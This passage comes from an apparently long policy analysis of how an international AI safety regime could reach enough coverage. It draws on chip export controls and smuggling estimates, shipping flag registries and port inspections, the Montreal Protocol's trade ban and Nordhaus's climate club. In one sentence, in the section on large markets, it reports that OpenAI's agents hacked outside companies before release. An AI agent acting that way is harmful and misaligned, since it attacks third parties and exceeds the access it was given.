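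Under the minimum tax, Germany can collect €10 million from its own company without inspecting the haven, and that fully replaces the tax the haven didn't collect. No AI rule can do the same, because by the time a government fines a developer for skipping safety tests abroad, the developer may have trained and released the model. A fine large enough to remove the profit might deter a developer that expects to be caught. Otherwise the home country has to check what is happening inside a foreign data center, which requires the host's help or evidence from the chips themselves.

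## Estimate how many chips escape: evidence from export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most powerful AI chips out of China. This is the closest anyone has come to a field test of leakage in AI compute. On the best available estimates, smugglers had moved about 3 percent of the world's AI compute into China by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies rented a similar share abroad in 2026. Those are small shares of the world's compute, but together they may amount to about half of the compute available to Chinese developers.

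### The rules in late 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and has both tightened and loosened them. It restricted advanced chips in 2022, extended the restrictions in 2023, and in April 2025 added the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted the H20 restriction three months later. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the rules for chips better than the H20, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS now decides case by case whether to license their export to China, instead of presuming refusal. An exporter can send China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. BIS still presumes refusal for newer chips, such as Nvidia's B200.

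Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent abroad the chips it could not import. A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A supplier now needs a license for chips that it knows will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about a year to reach the EU AI Act's compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

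The same rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license. The estimates below therefore cover a period when the rules were looser.

### Diverted chips

Because there are no public sales figures for smuggled chips, analysts scale up from the cases that prosecutors and reporters have found. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell. Across that range, smuggled chips could have made up 1 to 30 percent of the compute China acquired that year for running models.

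Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents escaped export controls in 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure averages two estimates, one of chips that left legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale in China.

The estimate of chips leaving supply chains rests on a list of alleged cases that add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that, and no court has ruled on either:

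- US prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. Accounts of the indictment differ. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says that the defendants shipped $150 million of servers in April and May 2025, while Epoch AI gives $510 million for the same two months.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

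A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation shows where the uncertainty comes from. If three quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and everything in the smaller cases reached China, the total is about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI takes off roughly a fifth for inaccurate reports, which leaves 153,000. It then assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of all diversion, a rate it bases partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives about 610,000, not far from Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this half of the estimate.

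The estimate would be about 190,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of all diversion, and 1.5 million if they had found 10 percent. Nearly all of that range comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

The estimate of chips on sale in China uses the CNAS method and has a median of 700,000. It agrees fairly well with the other half of the analysis, but both rely on some of the same news reports, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, extended the CNAS figure into 2025 and got 452,000.

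Trade statistics provide a way to check smuggling estimates without relying on cases where smugglers were caught. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Super Micro case implies a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers smuggled at that price, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have passed through Malaysia.

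More recent figures suggest that smuggling continued in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or under 3 percent of the stock expected at the end of 2026. The paper also finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, which at the Super Micro price would be about 620,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2 percent of the year's expected sales. This conversion is biased upward because some of the trade is in ordinary servers, and downward because newer chips cost less per unit of computing power.

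Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long denied that Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after learning that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips. Huang maintained that Nvidia had not violated export controls and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. The Justice Department is still investigating.

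The admission makes it hard to argue that leakage is zero, but it doesn't narrow the range. If the manufacturer can't account for more than a third of the chips that one customer imported, outside analysts are unlikely to do better. Public purchasing records are even less informative. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit, searched them for purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026 and found only 56 restricted chips.

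### Compute rented abroad

Smuggling estimates leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent, a Chinese technology company, access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. The companies did this openly, and American law allowed it at the time.

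The total compute China rents from the cloud is harder to establish than the individual deals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud providers don't publish the figure, if they track it. The ServerNews estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 would be 5 percent of all compute sold by the start of that year, or 2 percent of what the world is likely to have by the end of it.

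Governments can probably block chip rentals more easily than smuggling, because a large data center has a fixed location and its tenants sign contracts. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that within weeks of the November rule, Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, which gives operators a strong reason to seek licenses or exemptions. Some customers who can no longer rent may also turn to smugglers. During the few months in 2025 when the H20 was restricted, more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips reached China, according to a *Financial Times* investigation that Epoch AI cites.

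Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, projects that the United States will have about 6 times as much compute as Chinese firms can use in 2027. The ratio would be 12 if the government shut down smuggling and unlicensed renting and stopped licensing H200 exports. Those three sources together therefore provide half of the compute Chinese firms can use. That half equals a twelfth of American compute, or about 6 percent of the world's if the American share stays near 72 percent. It includes legal H200 exports, so leakage alone would be a little lower.

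### Chips that China makes itself

Chips that Huawei makes did not leak out of the regime, so they don't count toward ℓ. They still reduce coverage by adding to the compute that was never inside it.

Huawei's chips don't add much compute so far. Its expected output for 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If Nvidia keeps its 65 percent share of world sales, that is under 900,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 3 percent of the year's new compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if China can't buy foreign memory chips.

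Chinese chips are also lower in quality. By Cottier and Bye's figures, the chips at Huawei's Horinger site average about 0.7 of an H100 each. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years.

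Running a finished model is less demanding than training one, and Huawei has made more progress there. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This matters for coverage even if DeepSeek still trains on Nvidia chips, because using Ascend chips to serve customers frees Nvidia chips for training.

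### Do controls slow a rival or speed it up?

Anthropic and others who favor strict controls argue that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute, and that it can safely slow its own frontier development only if China slows too. Huang and others reply that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American technology.

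Black-market prices suggest that export controls have a real effect. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if Huawei could supply enough good chips. Beijing's push for self-reliance and the commercial use of Huawei's chips give some support to Huang's view. But after the United States lifted its restriction on the H20, China imposed its own restrictions on importing the chip, and offering to sell China more chips can't keep it dependent if its government won't let companies buy them.

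The table shows Rhodium's projections of American compute in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese firms will be able to use. The multiple depends heavily on how many chips escape export controls.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | It grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with renting allowed through large US cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If Huang is entirely right that strict controls cause China's chip industry to succeed and looser ones would have held it back, the gap in 2030 is 5 under either policy, and strict controls still produce a much larger gap in 2027. On these numbers, the self-sufficiency argument is not a good reason to loosen controls before 2030. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because export controls no longer constrain a country that makes enough of its own chips. This matters more for an AI safety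 regime that needs ten years of restraint than for one that needs three.

Similar arguments surrounded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Its lists covered arms, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government policed its own companies.

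The most notorious leak came from two of those companies. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The public learned of the leak only in 1987. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the equipment arrived, so its military effect remains disputed.

Scholars generally credit CoCom with limited success. Mastanduno (1992) argues in *Economic Containment* that the allies could sustain a narrow embargo on militarily useful technology, but not the broader economic warfare that Washington sometimes wanted. *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a National Academy of Sciences panel report, is consistent with this view. It recommended shorter control lists and warned that the United States could achieve little alone when other countries sold the same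 goods.

Computers are the closest parallel to AI chips. Despite CoCom's embargo, the Soviet bloc copied IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. It began producing its own version in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet industry had so many other problems that nobody can tell how much of the delay the embargo caused.

### A range for ℓ

The table converts the two kinds of leakage into shares of world compute. The central figure for renting uses the amount of compute that probably existed in mid-2026.

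| Channel | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of world compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 3 (1.5 to 8) |
| Rented abroad by Chinese companies in 2026 | About 1 million | 3 (2 to 5) |
| Both | About 1.7 million | 6 (3.5 to 13) |

For a regime that denies chips to outsiders, a defensible range for ℓ is therefore 3.5 to 13 percent, with a central figure of 6 percent, close to what Rhodium's projections imply. Both ends of the range are somewhat extreme because they assume that the two estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the November rule ends most renting without driving the renters to smugglers, ℓ would fall to about 3 percent.

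With denial, however, ℓ understates what the outsider gains. Chinese companies legally held about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so another 1.7 million would more than double their supply. On Epoch AI's figures, smuggled chips would be a third of China's compute, but the total is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, using a method that its author admits involves a lot of guessing. Smuggled chips would be a little under a quarter of that total.

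A regime that monitors chips its members already hold should lose fewer of them than export controls do. None of the cases in Epoch AI's list involves the five hyperscalers, which own most of the world's compute. The diverted chips came mainly through server makers, resellers and small cloud companies. Smaller owners hold about 4 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's ownership data, and if that figure includes all the smuggled chips, about one in six has gone to China. Monitoring alone also creates a smaller black market, since outsiders can buy chips openly and have no reason to pay double. A reasonable estimate is that under 1 percent of chips would go missing if members keep their compute in a few very large data centers, and up to 3 percent if the regime includes many small owners.

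But a member can break safety rules without moving any chips, which export-control data don't measure. If inspectors can't see how members use a tenth of their chips, that compute also counts as lost. This raises ℓ by about 10 percentage points, more than the likely loss from smuggling and renting combined. A monitoring regime therefore has a low ℓ only if its inspections work, while a denial regime can lose chips even when every member is honest.

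With a joining threshold of 0.72, a regime needs coverage on paper of 0.73 if ℓ is 1 percent, 0.77 if it is 6 percent and 0.83 if it is 13 percent. The three largest labs have just under 74 percent of the five leading labs' compute, so they could meet the threshold if 1 percent leaked but would need Meta to join as well if 3 percent did. The difference between those two leakage rates is much smaller than the error in the estimates of what each lab uses, so a regime that depends on those three labs alone has almost no margin for leakage.

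## Choose where to enforce: evidence from shipping

A regime can bind an AI developer through the developer's home country, or at a step the developer can't avoid, such as buying or renting chips. Governments have tried both approaches on merchant ships, which can change nationality with little more than paperwork. Enforcement at ports has generally worked better than enforcement by the countries whose flags the ships fly, but only for ships that need those ports.

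### Flags of convenience

A merchant ship flies the flag of the country where its owner registers it, and on the open sea that country is responsible for enforcing safety and labor rules on board. An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships with few conditions about nationality, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience. Owners choose open registries to pay less tax, hire cheaper foreign crews and sometimes escape strict supervision. The registry collects fees, so even a country with almost no shipping industry can profit from attracting ships.

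At the start of 2026, owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets, while the largest registries were in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Liberia's registry holds 17.4 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, Panama's 15.2 percent and the Marshall Islands' 12.5 percent, or 45.1 percent together, as The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) reports. The ten largest open registries hold 55 percent, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Greek owners have the largest fleet, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag.

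### How ports check foreign ships

Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), 27 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships to a common standard. An inspector checks a ship's certificates, equipment and working conditions and records any deficiencies. If the deficiencies are serious, the port detains the ship until the owner fixes them, and members can ban a ship they have detained several times. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 60 percent of them and detained the ship in 688 cases, or 4.18 percent, and members banned 19 ships.

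The members also rank flags by their detentions over three years. They allow a detention rate of 7 percent, with a margin on each side for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

Flags with more detentions than the upper limit go on a black list, those with fewer than the lower limit go on a white list, and the rest are grey. For a flag with about 250 inspections, the limits are roughly 25 and 10 detentions. Gibraltar had 6 detentions in 250 inspections and is white, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had 19 in 245 and is grey, and Comoros had 59 in 254 and is black. The current lists have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black, and they feed into each ship's risk profile, as HANSA's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* explains.

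Owners care about the risk profile because it determines how often ports inspect their ships. A low-risk ship can go two to three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship is due again after about six months. To count as low-risk, a ship needs a white-list flag whose government has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

Flag states often leave technical checks to private certifiers, so the ports rank the certifiers as well. In 2025 inspectors held the Norwegian certifier DNV responsible for 10 serious deficiencies across 53,064 certificates, and the Bulgarian Register of Shipping for 16 across 598. A developer that picks its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, so an AI regime that relies on outside auditors could keep the same kind of record on them.

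### Was there a race to the bottom?

If owners wanted only the weakest supervision, registries would compete to provide it and most ships would end up under the worst flags. To test this, the table totals the Paris MoU figures for 2023 to 2025.

| Flags | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, China and Japan | 1,082 | 21 | 1.9 |
| Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands | 17,216 | 781 | 4.5 |
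| The ten black-list flags | 2,424 | 397 | 16.4 |
| All flags | 49,762 | 2,001 | 4.0 |

Most ships did not register under the worst-performing flags. Black-list flags account for 5 percent of inspections and 20 percent of detentions, and the three giant registries have detention rates close to the average. But inspectors detained ships from those three more than twice as often as ships flagged in the main shipowning countries. The comparison is rough, because inspectors pick ships partly by risk and the fleets differ in age and type.

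The white list is also fairly lenient. Panama is on it despite a detention rate of 5.9 percent, well above average, because the yardstick is 7 percent. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, is more lenient still, giving each of the five largest open registries at most one negative mark out of 19, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026).

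The Maritime Executive argues that growth is now going to registries with good inspection records. Panama's tonnage fell by 3.9 percent while Malta's, with half Panama's detention rate, grew by 7.6 percent, according to ISL's figures. Two registries are thin evidence, but registries do have an incentive to maintain their standards, because a good record spares their customers extra inspections and so helps attract them.

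It's less clear how many accidents the inspections prevent. The Tokyo Memorandum, the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific, reports a strong correlation between its detention rate and a falling casualty rate, according to WorldPorts' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, but both rates would also fall if owners bought newer ships. In the Paris region, the detention rate instead rose from 2.99 percent in 2019 to 4.18 percent in 2025, and the members have found no single cause.

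### A rule that inspectors can see

Oil tankers are the best test of what a port can enforce, because one treaty applied two kinds of rule to the same ships. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) reports that after an average tanker delivered its cargo, about 400 tons of oil still clung to its tanks. The crew filled some tanks with seawater as ballast, washed out the others, and pumped the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. Tankers put a million tons or more of oil into the sea each year this way, about twice as much as accidents did.

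MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, limits these discharges. Near a coast, the discharged water must leave no visible oil. Farther out, a tanker may release up to 60 liters of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity per voyage. A tanker that carries 100,000 tons may therefore release less than 7 tons per voyage instead of 400.

MARPOL also requires equipment. Large tankers built after 1982 must have separate ballast tanks, which never hold oil, and a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Older tankers need one or the other.

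| | Discharge limits | Required equipment |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors look for | Oil behind a moving ship, or suspiciously clean tanks at the loading port | Tanks and washing gear, in any port |
| Who can act on a violation | In many cases only the flag state | Any port state, by detaining the ship |
| Cost of complying | Careful handling saves about $17,000 of oil a voyage | $5 million a ship and $1,500 a voyage for separate ballast tanks |

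The industry preferred the discharge limits, which were cheaper and would have eliminated nearly all the pollution if captains had obeyed them. But Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters*, found dramatically higher compliance with the equipment rule. Both rules applied to the same countries in the same years, so differences between countries or periods can't explain the result. Cost can't explain it either, since it favored the discharge limits, although independent tanker companies had less reason to save oil that belonged to their customers.

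Part of the explanation is who could detect and punish violations. A tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly broken the voyage limit, but only oil-exporting countries could notice, and they had little reason to delay their own customers. Even when a port state brings a case, the US National Academies explain, legal action by the flag state takes precedence unless the flag state has repeatedly failed to enforce the rules or the violation did major damage to a coastal state. A port that finds equipment missing can hold the ship without waiting for legal proceedings.

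The equipment rule also made violations harder to commit, because a captain whose ballast tanks have never held oil has no oily ballast to dump. *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (Mitchell 1994) attributes the success of such rules to preventing most violations and deterring the rest. The rules did not end illegal dumping by ships. The OECD later cited a study that put routine illegal discharges at the equivalent of more than eight *Exxon Valdez* spills a year. Ships also produce oily waste that separate ballast tanks don't prevent, such as engine-room sludge.

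### Why the equipment spread

A shipowner will install equipment once enough business depends on it. Suppose a tanker makes 200 voyages in its life and earns $100,000 from each (both figures are invented). Mitchell's $5 million then comes to $25,000 a voyage, or $26,500 with the extra running cost. An owner that refuses loses every voyage to a port that requires the equipment, so installing it pays once those ports account for more than 26.5 percent of the ship's voyages. The ship then carries the equipment on all its voyages, including those to ports that don't require it.

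That threshold depends on what a rejected ship can do instead. If it can replace each lost voyage with one that is half as profitable, the ports must cover 53 percent of the trade. If the replacement is 75 percent as profitable, they would have to cover 106 percent, so no number of ports is enough.

Port states have a tipping point like the one in Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory game. A country that requires the equipment when few tankers have it makes its own oil imports more expensive. Once most tankers have it, the requirement costs little, and a country without the requirement attracts the ships that others reject. Staying out of MARPOL doesn't help a registry, because the treaty's members apply its rules to every ship that visits their ports, even if the ship's flag state hasn't joined.

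Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, links the stronger rules to the United States replacing Britain as the leading advocate, since the United States cared more about the problem and had far more power over other countries. It had proposed double hulls, which cost even more than separate ballast tanks, and Mitchell reports that other countries accepted the tanks largely to avoid double hulls.

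After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress passed a law that phased in double hulls for oil tankers in American waters, including foreign ones. *Tank vessel construction standards*, in the United States Code, sets out the rule. An owner could avoid it only by giving up the American market, which few wanted to do. The IMO adopted a similar standard in 1992.

### The tankers that stay away

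Tankers carrying sanctioned oil have found enough business elsewhere. Since December 2022, the G7 countries and their partners have barred their shipping and insurance companies from handling Russian crude sold above a price cap. Traders responded by building up a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers that can deliver to buyers such as India and China without Western services. Estimates of its size range from several hundred ships to more than a thousand, depending on which ships are included. "Flag-hopping", in which a ship repeatedly changes registry, has surged along with this fleet, according to WorldPorts' *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*.

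A tanker can avoid inspection if the ports where it loads and unloads are both outside the rules, because inspectors along the route never board it. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships may pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, and so escape its inspections. Its inspectors detained oil tankers in only 2.7 percent of inspections in 2025, well below the average for all ships, but that figure covers only tankers that stopped at members' ports, so it doesn't measure how bad the others are.

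In the shipowner example, buyers of sanctioned oil offer voyages that pay at least as well as the ones the owner loses, so the remaining ports can't make the owner comply, however many of them enforce the rule. Closing more Western ports to these ships still raises their costs, but it can't force compliance the way the equipment rule did.

Governments have therefore begun to target individual ships. By October 2025 the EU had barred 557 from its ports and from many European shipping services. Some ships fly false flags, claiming a registry that never accepted them. This leaves them without a nationality, and the law of the sea allows a warship to board a ship it reasonably suspects of having none. France boarded the tanker *Boracay* in September 2025 and the *Grinch* in January 2026 over doubts about their flags. But ships have to be boarded one at a time, and a tanker with a genuine flag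 from a lax registry is much harder to stop.

The regional inspection agreements also shared more information in 2025. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the IMO's legal committee is drafting guidelines on ship registration, partly to deal with fraud, but they will not be mandatory.

### What would serve as a port for AI

An AI equivalent of a port must have few substitutes, a standard that inspectors can see is being met, and an enforcer willing to turn business away. Inspectors could not see whether ships were obeying the discharge limits, and enforcers were often unwilling to turn ships away. The shadow fleet can avoid Western ports by using others. None of the places where governments could enforce AI safety rules meets all three conditions.

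| Enforcement point | How a developer could avoid it | What an inspector could see | Likely enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | Move, or start elsewhere | Whatever local law allows | A government that may want its own developers to win |
| Chip sales | Use chips already sold, smuggled chips or Chinese ones | The buyer, the quantity and any controls built into the chip | The United States and its allies |
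| Cloud services | Own the chips | The customer and how much compute it uses | Cloud companies, under government orders |
| Large markets | Use the model internally or sell it elsewhere | The released model and its test records | Governments of countries with many customers |

A home country has the widest legal powers, and moving an AI company is harder than reflagging a ship. But developers in countries that refuse the rules don't have to move. Home-country rules also have no equivalent of the port inspections that push Liberia and Malta to keep their standards up. If other countries accept a developer's models whatever its home regulator does, the developer loses no customers when that regulator relaxes its rules.

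Enforcing rules through cloud services would miss developers that own their chips, just as enforcing them in port misses tankers that pass by without stopping. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which use about half of the five leading labs' compute, run mostly on their own companies' chips and have little need for an outside cloud company.

Large markets have more leverage over a developer that wants customers. A country can refuse a model that lacks adequate safety tests, wherever it was trained, just as the United States closes its waters to single-hulled tankers. But some of the danger comes before release. OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies before OpenAI had put the model on sale, so a rule about sales would not have stopped them. Foreign markets also have less leverage over Chinese developers, who have a large home market to fall back on.

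Chip sales are the closest equivalent to a port for enforcing AI rules, because Nvidia and Google design the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute and Huawei can't yet replace them. But the US government is a less dependable enforcer, because its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China lasted only three months. No tanker owner would spend $5 million to comply with a rule that might be dropped so soon.

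A sale is also the wrong time to check whether a developer will test its models or pause when they become dangerous, because those rules govern conduct, like the discharge limits. An enforcer can then check what is built into the hardware, such as a feature that reports a chip's location or one that prevents it from joining a cluster above a set size. The size limit would be closer to separate ballast tanks, because it would block a large training run instead of only recording it. Neither feature could distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one.

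For rules that differ this much, Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recommends separate but connected agreements, each with the enforcement that suits it. He argues that a treaty that bundles everything together is only as strong as its most weakly enforced part. For AI, his approach would mean making chip sales conditional on hardware requirements and market access conditional on safety tests. A country that refused one agreement could still join the other, and a dispute over how to test models would not hold up controls on chips.

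The hardware part would take time to reach the joining threshold. If Nvidia and Google attached the requirements to every chip they sold from January 2027, and kept their combined 85 percent share of sales while sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, those chips would make up about 52 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2027 and 72 percent at the end of 2028. The 2028 share only just meets the 72 percent threshold for a free-riding gain of 0.4, and leakage of 6 percent would reduce effective coverage to 68 percent.

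## Choose measures that make staying outside costly

A regime can reach high coverage and still lose members that expect to do better outside. For a lab with a lead worth L = 0.3 and a free-riding gain of W = 0.4, the joining threshold was 1.47, which no regime can reach. Members can lower it by making membership more valuable or by penalizing outsiders. If the outsider penalty at full coverage, P, is 0.5, the threshold becomes

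c* = 0.5876 / (0.80 + 0.5 − 0.4) = 0.5876 / 0.9 = 0.65

The table shows the payoffs as the five leading labs join, largest first. Coverage is the members' share of the five labs' combined compute.

| Latest lab to join | Coverage (%) | Payoff inside | Payoff outside, no penalty | Payoff outside, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28 | −0.06 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Google DeepMind | 54 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
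| Anthropic | 74 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Meta | 90 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| SpaceXAI | 100 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Without a penalty, staying outside becomes more attractive with every lab that joins, because outsiders benefit from more safety without contributing to it. A penalty larger than the gain from free-riding reverses this. Each new member then makes the penalty heavier, which gives the remaining labs more reason to join.

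The same effect makes a small regime weak. If OpenAI is the only member, the penalty is 0.14, and OpenAI is about 0.34 worse off than an outsider. The formula may overstate the penalty that small regimes impose, since it assumes that the penalty grows in proportion to coverage. If it grows with the square of coverage, the threshold is 0.76.

Different measures change different terms of the formula. The last column shows how far a change of 0.1 in each term moves the threshold from 0.65.

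| Measure | Term it changes | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deny outsiders chips or ban their AI services | Raises P | 0.59 |
| Share compute or testing facilities with members | Raises ΔV | 0.59 |
| Pay countries to join or cover their compliance costs | Raises V₀ or lowers C | 0.54 |
| Make members that leave give up their chips | Lowers L | 0.54 |

Payments do more per unit because a new member gets them in full at any level of coverage. But other members have to fund them, which raises those members' costs. Top-up taxes on profits in havens work mainly by lowering L, while port inspections work mainly through P.

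### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders is the best-known penalty of this kind. The original text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined, within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989. From 1993, it also barred developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to those countries. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, ban imports of those products from outsiders, and study a ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

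A country outside the treaty could avoid the import bans by keeping to the treaty's limits and reporting its data, so the bans penalized free riding rather than the mere refusal to sign. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, according to the OECD, and every UN member has since joined.

Scholars disagree about how much of this the trade ban explains. Barrett gives it much of the credit. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and their threat worked. There are few such episodes to study, because members don't have to impose sanctions if the threat of them is enough or if countries would have complied anyway.

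Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, puts more weight on costs and benefits. The United States readily adopted the Montreal Protocol but rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Sunstein attributes the difference to what Americans thought each treaty would cost and achieve. Industry could replace many uses of ozone-depleting chemicals fairly cheaply, while cutting carbon emissions would have affected the whole economy.

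The two explanations fit different countries. The United States was large enough to gain a lot from its own cuts, so low costs may have been enough for it to join. A small country that imported its chemicals would get the same ozone layer whether or not it joined. Cheap substitutes made joining easier for that country, but the trade ban gave it a reason to join.

Rich members of the Montreal Protocol also paid developing countries' compliance costs. Barrett argues that such payments do little by themselves to make a treaty enforceable, because somebody then has to make the rich countries pay. In this case, the payments made joining attractive to poor countries and made it fairer to threaten them with sanctions. The protocol combined cheap substitutes, payments and a trade ban, so nobody can say with much confidence how many members it would have had without the ban.

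An AI regime will probably depend more on penalties than the Montreal Protocol did. No company stood to gain a decisive advantage by being the last to give up ozone-depleting chemicals, so cheap substitutes could help that treaty more than cheap compliance would help an AI regime.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a broader penalty for countries that refuse to cut carbon emissions. Club members would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, such as $25 a ton, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Nordhaus preferred this to a tariff based on the carbon in each product because a carbon-based tariff would affect too little trade. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so such a tariff would barely affect its coal power plants. A ban on outsiders' AI services would likewise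 do little to a developer that uses its models mostly at home.

Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions, each acting in its own economic interest. With no tariff, no region joins. At a price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent brings in all of them. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieves more than 90 percent of the possible gains, but at $100 even a 10 percent tariff does not bring in every region. Nordhaus also started the model with the Kyoto Protocol's original members and no tariff, and the coalition collapsed every time.

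One example shows where the incentive comes from. The other high-income countries have joined, the carbon price is $25, and the United States is deciding whether to join too. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of a 4 percent tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
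| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

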